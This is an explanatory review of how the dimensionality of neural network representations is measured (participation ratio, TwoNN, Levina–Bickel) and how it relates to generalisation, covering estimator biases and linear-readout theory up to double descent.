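# Representational dimensionality and generalisation in neural networks

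## What the dimension of a representation is and how it is measured

The dimension of a neural network's representations measures how many independent ways its internal activity varies as the input changes. Researchers study it because it may be related to generalisation, which is how well a trained network performs on inputs outside its training data. There are two plausible arguments about this link, and they lead to opposite predictions. Researchers also use the word "dimension" for several quantities, which can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same network.

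A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before it. A layer with $n$ units therefore turns an image into a list of $n$ numbers, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and turns a dataset of $N$ images into a cloud of $N$ such points. "Representation" can mean either the single point or the cloud. The number of dimensions can be very large. VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier studied in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019), has 802,816 units in its first pooling layer and 4,096 in its last hidden layer (the last one before the output).

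Compression can help a network generalise by removing nuisance variation. Photographs of one dog differ in lighting, camera angle and background, none of which matters for naming the animal. If successive layers remove that variation, photographs of dogs end up close together, a simple rule can separate them from photographs of cats, and a new dog photograph in odd lighting should still fall near the other dogs. High dimension can help because it preserves information that later layers could not recover if an earlier layer discarded it. A representation that holds only what separates dogs from cats cannot be used to tell breeds apart, whereas one that keeps many directions of variation can serve many tasks, each with its own linear readout (a weighted sum of the activations).

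Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, describe the popular view that low-dimensional representations generalise better, are more robust to noise and separate categories more cleanly. They also describe the opposing view that high-dimensional representations make fuller use of a network's capacity and allow more linear readouts. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, review recordings from animal brains and think that more dimensions make it easier to read out several variables without interference, but that too many can harm generalisation.

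### Linear dimension

Most measures start from the covariance matrix of the cloud, which contains the covariance between every pair of units' activations over the dataset. Its eigenvalues, listed in descending order $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$, form the eigenspectrum. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the cloud along one principal component. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the cloud spreads along them. Measures that summarise the eigenspectrum in one number are measures of linear dimension, because they count straight directions.

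The *ambient dimension* is $n$ itself, the number of units. It is a fact about the architecture and carries no information about the data.

The *rank* is the number of eigenvalues above zero, which equals the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole centred cloud. It cannot exceed $N-1$, because $N$ points always fit in a flat subspace of that dimension (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*). Even slight noise in every direction raises the rank to its maximum.

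The *number of principal components for 90% of the variance* is the smallest $u$ for which $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_u$ reaches 90% of the sum of all eigenvalues. Some papers use 99% instead, or another rule such as counting the eigenvalues above a set fraction of the largest one. Binnie and colleagues warn that the result can depend heavily on the threshold. A clear drop in the eigenspectrum would show where to set the threshold, but Ansuini and colleagues found only a smooth decline in trained image classifiers.

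The *participation ratio* avoids a threshold. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Many papers call it "effective dimension".

A layer of four units whose activations have covariance eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0 has ambient dimension 4 and rank 3. The first component carries 4/6 (67%) of the variance and the first two carry 83%, so it takes all three to reach 90%. The participation ratio is $(4+1+1+0)^2 / (16+1+1+0) = 36/18 = 2$. It is below the rank because the variance is larger in one direction than in the other two.

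In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe the participation ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio and the rank both equal $D$. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank to $D+1$ but barely changes the participation ratio, which never exceeds the rank. They also cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is 20, the 20 largest components typically hold 70–80% of the variance.

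The last linear measure is the *decay exponent* $\alpha$, which describes how fast the eigenvalues decay when they roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. The eigenspectrum is then roughly a straight line of slope $-\alpha$ on a plot with logarithmic axes. A small $\alpha$ means slow decay and high linear dimension. The table gives the other measures for exact power laws in a layer of 1,000 units.

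| Decay exponent | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 99% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 815 | 981 | 510 |
| 1 | 473 | 928 | 34 |
| 2 | 6 | 57 | 2.5 |

In the middle row, where $\alpha = 1$, the participation ratio is 34 and the 90% count is 473, although both measure linear dimension. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so it mostly reflects the few largest ones, while the 90% count depends on the long tail. The rule of thumb fails here too, since the top 34 components hold only 55% of the variance. The participation ratio is easier to interpret when the eigenvalues fall off exponentially. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes it as picking out the characteristic scale of the decay, and for $\lambda_i \propto e^{-i/s}$ with large $s$ the participation ratio is about $2s$.

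All the variance-weighted measures assume that directions with more variance matter more. Elmoznino and Bonner offer some support for this, noting that training tends to increase variance along directions that help with the task, and that networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance components but different low-variance ones. They also give the main objection, that a normalisation step can arbitrarily rescale the variance of any direction, so they advise comparing values of these measures only between networks of similar architecture.

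### Intrinsic dimension

Linear measures overstate how many coordinates a curved cloud needs. Points spread evenly around a circle in the plane have two equal covariance eigenvalues, so their rank and participation ratio are both 2. Yet one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on the circle. The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud, even a curved one, and for the circle it is 1.

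The linear dimension can exceed the intrinsic dimension by any amount. Jazayeri and Ostojic use the example of a ring bent out of its plane, which occupies three or more linear dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of 1. A closed curve with the six coordinates $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \cos 3\theta, \sin 3\theta$ has a participation ratio of exactly 6, although $\theta$ alone describes it. The activity of the neurons that track a mouse's head direction also forms a twisted ring, with an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a much larger linear dimension.

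The participation ratio can also fall below the intrinsic dimension. Stretching a ball into a long cigar makes one eigenvalue dominate and the participation ratio drop towards 1, but locating a point inside still takes as many coordinates as before. So neither a low participation ratio nor a low intrinsic dimension implies the other.

A sufficiently wiggly curve passes through any finite set of points, so the fewest coordinates needed to describe a finite dataset would always be one. Binnie and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension belongs to the underlying shape the data come from, not to the dataset itself, and that a sample can only provide an estimate of it. Every estimator therefore assumes something about how points scatter over that shape.

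### TwoNN: an estimate from two neighbours

The most common estimator in work on neural networks is probably TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each point, it uses only the distances $r_1$ to the nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to the second nearest.

Suppose the points around some point scatter at random, with constant density, over a $d$-dimensional patch. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. The ball that reaches out to the first neighbour therefore has a volume proportional to $r_1^d$, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has a volume proportional to $r_2^d - r_1^d$. Under constant density these two volumes are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution. The chance that the shell is more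 than $s$ times as large as the ball is then $1/(1+s)$, whatever the density. Write $\mu = r_2/r_1$. The shell is $\mu^d - 1$ times as large as the ball, so

$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-d} \quad \text{for } t \ge 1$$

The ratio of the distances from a point to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours follows a Pareto distribution with shape parameter $d$. Half of all points therefore have a ratio above $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so in high dimensions a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away.

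The logarithm of a Pareto variable follows an exponential distribution, here with mean $1/d$. The average of the log ratios over the dataset therefore estimates $1/d$, and the dimension is the number of points divided by the sum of the log ratios:

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}$$

Four points with ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 have log ratios that sum to 1.38, and dividing the number of points, $N = 4$, by this sum gives an estimated dimension of 2.9. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) replaces $N$ with $N-1$ to remove a small bias. This lowers the estimate to 2.2 here but makes no visible difference with thousands of points.

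Facco and colleagues estimated $d$ slightly differently. They sorted the ratios, plotted $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$, where $F$ is the share of points with a ratio no larger than $\mu$, and took the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. They left out the largest 10% of ratios because a few outliers can tilt the line. The estimate was 13.91 for 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. The main advantage of using so few neighbours is that the density needs to be constant only as far as the second neighbour.

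Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of VGG-16's 4,096-unit last hidden layer. They found a dimension of about 18, whereas capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components. To check that the gap came from the shape of the data cloud and not from the estimator, they ran TwoNN on a synthetic Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, and so the same eigenspectrum. The estimate was two orders of magnitude higher than for the real cloud. The real cloud must therefore have structure that the covariance matrix does not capture, and they took this as evidence that it is strongly curved.

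### Levina–Bickel and the choice of scale

An older estimator uses more neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, also assumed constant density near each point and derived the most likely dimension given the distances $T_1(x), \dots, T_k(x)$ from a point $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat m_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k} \log\big(T_k(x)/T_j(x)\big)}$$

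With $k=2$ the sum has one term, and the estimate at $x$ is $1/\log\mu$, which TwoNN also uses. The two methods pool the points differently. Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all points, and then over values of $k$ from 10 to 20. The TwoNN formula averages the inverses of the estimates and inverts the result. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, credits the physicist David MacKay with showing that this is the correct way to pool the points under the likelihood. The simple average fails for very small $k$, because $1/\log\mu$ has no finite mean when $k=2$. An estimate at a single point, before pooling, is called a *local intrinsic dimension*.

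The number of neighbours, $k$, sets the scale of the measurement. The estimate describes the fine structure of the cloud when $k$ is small and the neighbours are close by, and its overall layout when $k$ is large and they reach across it. For example, a line with some noise added looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from a distance. Doimo showed this with 20,000 points on a spiral in the plane, each shifted by a little random noise. The estimate was 2 when the typical distance to a neighbour was smaller than the noise, and 1 when it was more than ten times the noise. In between, it fell gradually from 2 to 1.

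Sample size has a similar effect, because more points mean closer neighbours. Levina and Bickel drew points from a five-dimensional Gaussian and raised the correlation $\rho$ between every pair of coordinates, which squeezes the cloud towards a line. Their estimate stayed near 5 until $\rho$ came very close to 1, even though the cloud's participation ratio falls to 2.5 at $\rho = 0.5$. Near the limit, 100 points looked like a line, whereas 2,000 points were dense enough to show the cloud's width in the other directions. TwoNN users exploit this dependence by recomputing the estimate on smaller and smaller random subsets, which pushes neighbours apart, and looking for a range of sizes over which the estimate stays flat.

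Estimates of a network representation's intrinsic dimension can change enough to alter a conclusion as the neighbourhood grows from local to global. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to a set of vision models with a range of neighbourhood sizes. The estimate fell steadily as the neighbourhood grew, and its correlation with performance was strongest when the neighbourhood was small. Intrinsic dimension values are therefore hard to compare unless their neighbourhood and sample sizes are known.

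Nearest-neighbour estimators can be proved to converge without assuming constant density. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, average $-\log\log(R_k/R_j)$ over the points, where $R_k$ and $R_j$ are the distances to the $k$-th and $j$-th neighbours. They prove that the result converges to $\log d$ plus a known constant for any distribution on a smooth surface whose density stays between two positive bounds. The Levina–Bickel estimator has a similar guarantee. Both guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited data, and convergence is slower in higher dimensions.

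### The whole dataset and the single class

In a classifier, the cloud of activations for the whole dataset can have a very different dimension from the cloud for a single class. For example, a layer of 100 units might represent ten classes, with the centre of each class at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis and the points of each class scattered around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction. The covariance matrix of the whole dataset then has nine eigenvalues of about 0.1, which come from the spread of the ten centres, and 91 tiny ones, so the whole-dataset participation ratio is 9.2. Within any one class, all 100 directions have equal variance, so the *within-class dimension* is 100. If each class were instead a short line segment, the within-class dimension would be 1, but the whole-dataset participation ratio would only fall to 9.0.

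When clusters are tight and well separated, the linear dimension of the whole dataset depends mostly on the number and placement of the classes. The extreme case is neural collapse, a late stage of training in which all examples of a class map to nearly the same point and the class centres are equally spaced.

Removing variation can even raise the participation ratio of the whole dataset. Suppose the ten-class cloud also varies along one extra direction, say image brightness, with a variance of 1 in every class. That direction dominates the eigenspectrum and holds the participation ratio down to 3.3. A layer that removes brightness raises it to about 9. By this measure the layer expands the representation, although it has only discarded information unrelated to the classes. Some papers that report compression may therefore be describing the same change as others that report expansion.

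For this reason, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how similar language models' outputs are, distinguishes three participation ratios: the average within groups, that of the group means, and that of all points pooled. Because the formula is nonlinear, the first two do not add up to the third. In the ten-class example, the three are 100, 9 and 9.2 respectively.

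The result of a nearest-neighbour estimator such as TwoNN depends on how many points each class has. With hundreds of points per class, a point's two nearest neighbours almost always belong to its own class, so TwoNN run on the whole dataset returns something close to the within-class dimension, and the arrangement of the class centres has little effect. With one or two points per class, the neighbours have to come from other classes, and the estimate depends on how the classes sit relative to each other. Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension separately for seven large categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 500 images each. To compare last hidden layers across networks, they used about 2,000 images from all of its roughly 1,000 categories and found values from about 12 to about 25. With only about two images per category, these values depend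 on how the classes are arranged, unlike the single-category estimates.

### What counts as generalising

The word "generalise" is as loose as "dimension", and studies that seem to disagree often test different things:

- **Test accuracy on the trained task.** The network classifies new images from the same classes, collected in the same way as its training data. Nuisance variation is the main obstacle here, so this is where the argument for compression is most natural.
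- **New classes.** Researchers freeze the network, feed it images of classes that were absent from training (a class-level shift), and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the frozen representations. The probe's accuracy measures what the representation makes available to a simple readout. A network that maps each of its ten training classes to a single point could score perfectly on its own task and still give the probe almost nothing to work with. Elmoznino and Bonner include a test on new categories for this reason.
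- **Corrupted inputs.** The classes stay the same, but the images carry noise, blur or other damage that the training data lacked.
- **Adversarial inputs.** Someone alters an image very slightly, choosing the change so that the network makes a mistake. Average accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to this test, because the attacker looks for the worst direction.

Neuroscientists also use "generalise" in another sense. They fit a linear map from a network's activations to recorded brain responses and say that the network generalises well if the map predicts the responses to images left out of the fit. This test uses no class labels, and a network can do well on it without being a good classifier.

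## How far the dimension estimates can be trusted

Any claim that dimension predicts generalisation rests on an estimate made from a limited set of inputs. The participation ratio is too low when the inputs are few and too high when the activations are noisy. Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension also have errors, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that they do not track intrinsic dimension in neural networks.

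### Too few inputs

A small sample makes variance look less evenly spread than it is. Take a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in each of $d$ directions, so that every true eigenvalue is 1 and the participation ratio is $d$. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix computed from $n$ points scatter around 1, some well above it and some well below. Their sum stays near $d$, but the sum of their squares grows to about $d(1 + d/n)$, which gives

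$$PR_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{d^2}{d(1+d/n)} = \frac{dn}{d+n}$$

With $d = 1000$ and $n = 500$ the measured value is about 333. However large $d$ is, the result stays below $n$.

| Number of inputs | Measured value when the true value is 100 | Measured value when the true value is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 48 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 500 | 83 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 909 |

With 100 inputs, a tenfold difference in dimension between two networks shrinks to less than twofold in the estimates. If one study used 10,000 images for the lower-dimensional network and another used 100 for the higher-dimensional one, the estimates would put them in the wrong order (99 against 91). Small samples especially affect estimates of within-class dimension, since datasets often contain only tens of images per class.

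Chun and colleagues derived a more general rule, which also covers brain recordings that capture only some of the neurons. The inverse of the measured participation ratio is approximately the sum of the inverses of the number of inputs, the number of recorded units and the true participation ratio. Researchers can observe every unit in an artificial network, so the term for recorded units drops out, leaving the formula above. The rule assumes that all inputs evoke responses of similar overall size. If a few inputs evoke much larger responses than the rest, the bias is worse, as if the sample contained fewer inputs.

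A corrected estimator reduces the bias in the participation ratio. The ratio's numerator and denominator both expand into averages of products of four activations. The bias comes from products that repeat an input or a unit where the true quantity requires two independent draws. The corrected estimator leaves those products out, which makes the numerator and denominator each unbiased, though their ratio keeps a small bias.

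The effect of the correction depends on the sample. In a synthetic test with a true dimension of 50, 100 units and 200 inputs, the uncorrected value should be about 29 according to the rule, while the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues then applied both versions to Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 units per layer, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they kept only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, and with 48 sentences it could not have exceeded 47. It still showed the same overall profile as the corrected one, with dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling, but it hid some of the finer differences between layers. So the bias seems to matter less for comparing layers on the same inputs than for comparing absolute values across studies.

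### Noise

Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. Suppose ten directions in a layer of 1,000 units each have a variance of 1 and the others have none, so the participation ratio is 10. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 in every direction raises it to 39, because the other 990 directions together now have almost as much variance as the original ten.

A trained network usually produces the same activations each time it processes the same input, so noise matters mainly when researchers average activations over a sample. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformers (the architecture behind most language models), measures dimension from the activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a set of contexts. The averages have errors with roughly equal variance in all directions, and this variance differed by a factor of 700 across random seeds.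 It tends to be larger in better models, because their representation of a token depends more on context, so an uncorrected comparison would be biased towards finding that better models have higher dimension. The study corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the participation ratio from the covariance between the halves, where independent errors cancel on average. Chun and colleagues do something similar with two repeated recordings.

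TwoNN, which relies on the smallest distances, is also sensitive to noise. Chun and colleagues found that it greatly overestimated the true local dimension of a synthetic curved cloud with added noise.

### A rise that should be impossible

Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension usually rise across the early layers of a trained network and fall across the later ones. Some researchers interpret this pattern as a sign that the network is forming abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer object to the measurement on two grounds.

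Their first objection is about the size of the error. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, repeated this 20 times for each dimension, and ran TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply with the true dimension. Using more or fewer neighbours did not remove it. This is probably because 5,000 points are so sparse in a high-dimensional ball that even nearest neighbours are far apart, and the density is not constant over such distances. Researchers already knew about this underestimation and usually treat the estimates as lower bounds. Layers could still be compared if the shortfall were consistent.

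The second objection is that it cannot be consistent, because the true intrinsic dimension never rises from one layer to the next. The proof uses a definition called the pointwise dimension. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of a point $x$. If this share shrinks like $r^d$ as $r$ goes to zero, the pointwise dimension at $x$ is $d$:

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

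Both TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator target this quantity.

Suppose a layer $f$ is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it increases the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor $L$. It then maps every point within $r$ of $x$ to a point within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so the share of the outputs within $Lr$ of $f(x)$ is at least the share of the inputs within $r$ of $x$. Taking logarithms preserves this inequality, but dividing by the logarithm of the radius reverses it, because that logarithm is negative for small radii. The factor $L$ adds only a constant to the logarithm of the radius, and this constant becomes negligible as $r$ shrinks. The dimension at $f(x)$ is therefore at most the dimension at $x$, even if the layer folds the data into a complicated shape.

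According to Schulte and Rügamer, linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation are all Lipschitz. Standard self-attention, which transformers use to combine information across tokens, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded, so for transformers the theorem holds on a bounded set of inputs. The theorem also holds when each class lies on its own separate surface. To check whether mixing classes might explain the contradiction, Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension separately for seven ImageNet classes in ResNet-34, an image classifier. The estimates still rose with depth.

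This is a strong argument against reading a rising curve as the network adding degrees of freedom, but a weaker one for concluding that the estimates carry no information. The theorem concerns the limit of vanishing distances, whereas an estimator works at the distance between neighbouring data points. At that scale a Lipschitz layer can easily make a cloud of points look higher-dimensional, for instance by thickening a nearly flat sheet. Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator should at minimum never give estimates that rise across layers, but any estimator that works at a finite scale could fail this test on some network.

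Their own result on language models shows that the limit can be far from useful. The set of possible prompts is countable, so the set of possible activations in any layer is also countable, and its intrinsic dimension is exactly zero. They do not extend this result to images because they regard pixels as a discrete recording of a continuous scene.

### What moves the estimates

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, had already called the rise in measured dimension with depth spurious and attributed it to stretching. Multiplying one coordinate of a point cloud by a large factor elongates the cloud so much that it looks one-dimensional. If a later layer undoes the stretch, the measured dimension rises again, although the true dimension stays the same throughout.

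The participation ratio is very sensitive to the scale of individual coordinates. Ten independent coordinates with a variance of 1 have a participation ratio of 10. Multiplying one of them by ten raises its variance to 100 and lowers the participation ratio to 1.2, though a linear readout can compensate by making one weight ten times smaller. Nearest-neighbour estimates are less sensitive. With 1,000 points, one coordinate has to be stretched by a factor of thousands before the points look one-dimensional.

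Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks on synthetic data in which each class generates its inputs through a hierarchy of rules. The estimated dimension fell at every layer, with no initial rise. They attribute the lack of a rise to their data having no noisy or irrelevant directions. The result is consistent with this explanation, but they did not add such directions to see whether a rise would appear.

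Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B). They took the final-token activations for 10,000 text prompts and estimated their dimension with Gride, a relative of TwoNN that compares the distances to the second and first neighbours, the fourth and second, and so on up to the 64th and 32nd. The estimates rose in the early layers, where the distances to near and far neighbours all grew by similar amounts. This pushes the ratios between distances towards one, which raises the estimate. For example, if the two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, the local estimate is 5.5. Adding 1 to both distances raises it to 10.5.

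Schulte and Rügamer ruled out two explanations for the growing distances. The ambient dimension is 4,096 in every layer of these models, so it cannot produce a change with depth. The average cosine similarity between prompts, which measures how closely their activation vectors align, also stayed fairly flat. The length of the activation vectors followed the neighbour distances closely, and Schulte and Rügamer consider it the likely cause. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying all activations by the same number leaves every distance ratio unchanged.

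Their last candidate does involve the shape of the cloud. They divided each eigenvalue by the sum of all eigenvalues to get its share $p_i$, then computed the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is high when variance spreads over many directions. The exponential of the entropy is another soft count of dimensions. In the four-unit example with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0, it is 2.4, while the participation ratio is 2. Across layers, the entropy rose and fell in much the same pattern as the intrinsic dimension estimates in the language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that published intrinsic dimension curves probably reflect how variance spreads over linear directions.

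This evidence is a resemblance between curves, and the eigenspectrum was not changed to test whether the estimates followed. The eigenspectrum alone also cannot explain the level of the estimates, since Ansuini and colleagues' Gaussian cloud had the same covariance, and so the same eigenspectrum, as the VGG-16 representation but a far higher TwoNN estimate.

### Variance and importance

Even an exact participation ratio could mislead, because it weights directions by variance, and a network may rely heavily on low-variance directions. In *Representation Biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) review experiments that show this in networks whose computations are known exactly. The networks received 32 binary inputs and learned two independent classifications. The easy one was to report the value of a single input, and the hard one, 4-parity, was to report whether the sum of four other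 inputs was odd. The trained networks did both perfectly on new inputs, and both answers could be read linearly from the last hidden layer. But the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance, and the hard one about 5%.

This is partly because networks learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other reason is that a network can compute parity in several ways that are not linearly equivalent, which spreads the related variance over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers.

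The effect on the participation ratio can be large. Suppose the easy feature takes up one direction with 50% of the variance, the hard feature takes up another with 5%, and the remaining 45% is spread evenly over 45 directions. The participation ratio is then 3.9. Removing the hard feature lowers it only to 3.5, even though this also removes the ability to do half the task. Removing the easy feature instead raises it to 36.

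As Lampinen and colleagues point out, all but two dimensions of that last layer must be irrelevant to the network's two outputs, so a measure that ignored variance and counted every direction equally would count mostly noise. Linear probes are less affected by variance, because a readout can in principle amplify a weak direction, but regularisation (a penalty on large weights) brings back the bias towards high-variance directions.

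### What to check in a reported correlation

These problems suggest some checks before believing that dimension goes with better or worse generalisation in a set of networks:

- The estimator. Linear and intrinsic dimension are not interchangeable. For grid cells, which track a rat's position, Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, reports about six linear dimensions but an intrinsic dimension of two.
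- The sample size. It should be the same for every network and well above the reported dimension. A participation ratio close to the number of inputs mostly reflects the number of inputs. For nearest-neighbour estimates, the neighbourhood size should also be the same.
- The layer. The last layer of a language model can be unrepresentative, because a final normalisation step changes it drastically. In Schulte and Rügamer's experiments it made the vectors much longer in Llama and Mistral and much shorter in Pythia. If the authors tried many layers and report the best one, some of the correlation may be luck.
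- Pooling. A convolutional layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid has 100,352 units, but averaging over the grid leaves 512 and discards all variation in position. In language models, using the last token of each prompt gives a different cloud from using all the tokens of one prompt.
- Normalisation. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation undoes a stretch along a single unit. It does nothing about a stretch along a direction that many units share equally. In the ten-coordinate example, the participation ratio would stay at 1.2.
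- The mix of architectures. Networks from different families differ in width, normalisation and training as well as in accuracy, and any of these can produce a correlation with dimension. A correlation that also holds among networks of one family is much better evidence. Researchers still dispute whether comparing dimension across families is meaningful.

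## Theory: when extra dimensions help a linear readout and when they hurt

Most theory about dimension and generalisation concerns linear readouts, such as a linear probe or the last layer of a classifier. Extra dimensions let a readout reproduce more labellings of the same points, but they also add weights to estimate from the same number of examples.

### Counting the labellings a readout can realise

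A readout that sorts points into two classes computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. The points where the sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. In two dimensions this is a straight line, and no straight line can separate the corners of a square if diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners do not. If the square is centred on the origin with its sides parallel to the axes, adding the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate lets a plane separate the labels, because the product is positive for one diagonal pair and negative for the other.

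In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings a hyperplane can realise. With two possible labels, $p$ points have $2^p$ labellings. Suppose the points lie in $N$ dimensions in general position, meaning that they do not line up by coincidence. A hyperplane through the origin can then realise

$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{j}$$

of them. A free threshold works like one more dimension, so the square has $p=4$ and $N=3$. The formula gives 14 of 16 labellings, and the two missing ones are the diagonal labellings.

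The proof adds one point at a time. Every labelling of the first $p$ points that a hyperplane can realise extends to the new point with at least one label. Both labels are possible exactly when some hyperplane that realises the labelling passes through the new point, because tilting it slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for $C(p,N-1)$ labellings. Hence $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$, which gives the sum above.

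As the dimension $N$ grows, the share of labellings a linear readout can realise rises sharply. With $p = 100$ points, a hyperplane can realise about 2% of all labellings in 40 dimensions, exactly half in 50 and about 98% in 60. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a smooth approximation for large $p$, in which the rise is always centred on $N = p/2$. When $N \geq p$, the readout can realise every labelling.

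This is the basic argument for high dimension, but it has two limits. Cover's count uses the rank of the cloud, so a direction with almost no variance counts as much as any other. The count also applies only to points the readout was trained on. A readout that can reproduce every labelling can reproduce random ones too, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will label a new point correctly.

### The cost of estimating more weights

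The cost of extra dimensions shows up in linear regression. Suppose a representation has $k$ independent features, each Gaussian with variance 1, so that its participation ratio is $k$. The target is a weighted sum of independent features plus random noise, and some of the features it depends on may be missing from the representation. Least squares fits the readout to $n$ examples. For $k < n-1$, the expected squared error on a new example is

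$$\text{error} = (\text{noise variance} + \text{missed signal}) \times \frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

The first factor is the error of the best possible readout of these $k$ features. Signal carried by missing features behaves like extra noise, because it is independent of everything the readout can use. The second factor accounts for error in estimating the weights. Each of the $k$ weights adds $1/(n-k-1)$ of the first factor to the error, so the total is the first factor times $1 + k/(n-k-1)$, which equals the ratio in the formula. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) credits Breiman and Freedman with deriving the error for this regime.

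Let the noise variance be 1 and the target's total variance be 4, spread equally over 10 directions. A representation with $k=5$ contains half of these directions, and one with $k \ge 10$ contains all of them plus $k-10$ useless ones.

| Dimensions $k$ | Error with 100 examples | Error with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.16 | 3.02 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 1.05 |
| 90 | 11.0 | 1.10 |

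With 100 examples, the error has a clear minimum at $k=10$. With 1,000 examples, the minimum is still at $k=10$, but keeping 40 useless directions adds almost no error, and discarding a useful direction increases the error far more than keeping a useless one.

Dimension alone does not determine the error, even at a fixed sample size. A 10-dimensional representation with five of the useful directions and five useless ones misses half the signal, and its error with 100 examples is 3.3. It has the same participation ratio as the 10-dimensional representation with an error of 1.1, but it does worse than the 50-dimensional one. Comparing the 50-dimensional representation with the worse 10-dimensional one would therefore suggest that high dimension helps, while comparing it with the better one would suggest that high dimension hurts.

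For clarity, *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) starts from the strong assumption that features have equal variance in every direction. It notes that such features amount to white noise and are often of little practical use.

### More dimensions than examples

The formula diverges as $k$ approaches $n$. Beyond that point, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains, and gradient descent with a suitable initialisation converges towards the one with the smallest norm. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, analysed the error of this minimum-norm readout and found that it falls again as $k$ grows past $n$. The fall, rise and second fall of the error is known as double descent. For $k \ge n+2$ the expected error is

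$$(\text{captured signal})\left(1-\frac{n}{k}\right) + (\text{noise variance} + \text{missed signal})\left(1+\frac{n}{k-n-1}\right)$$

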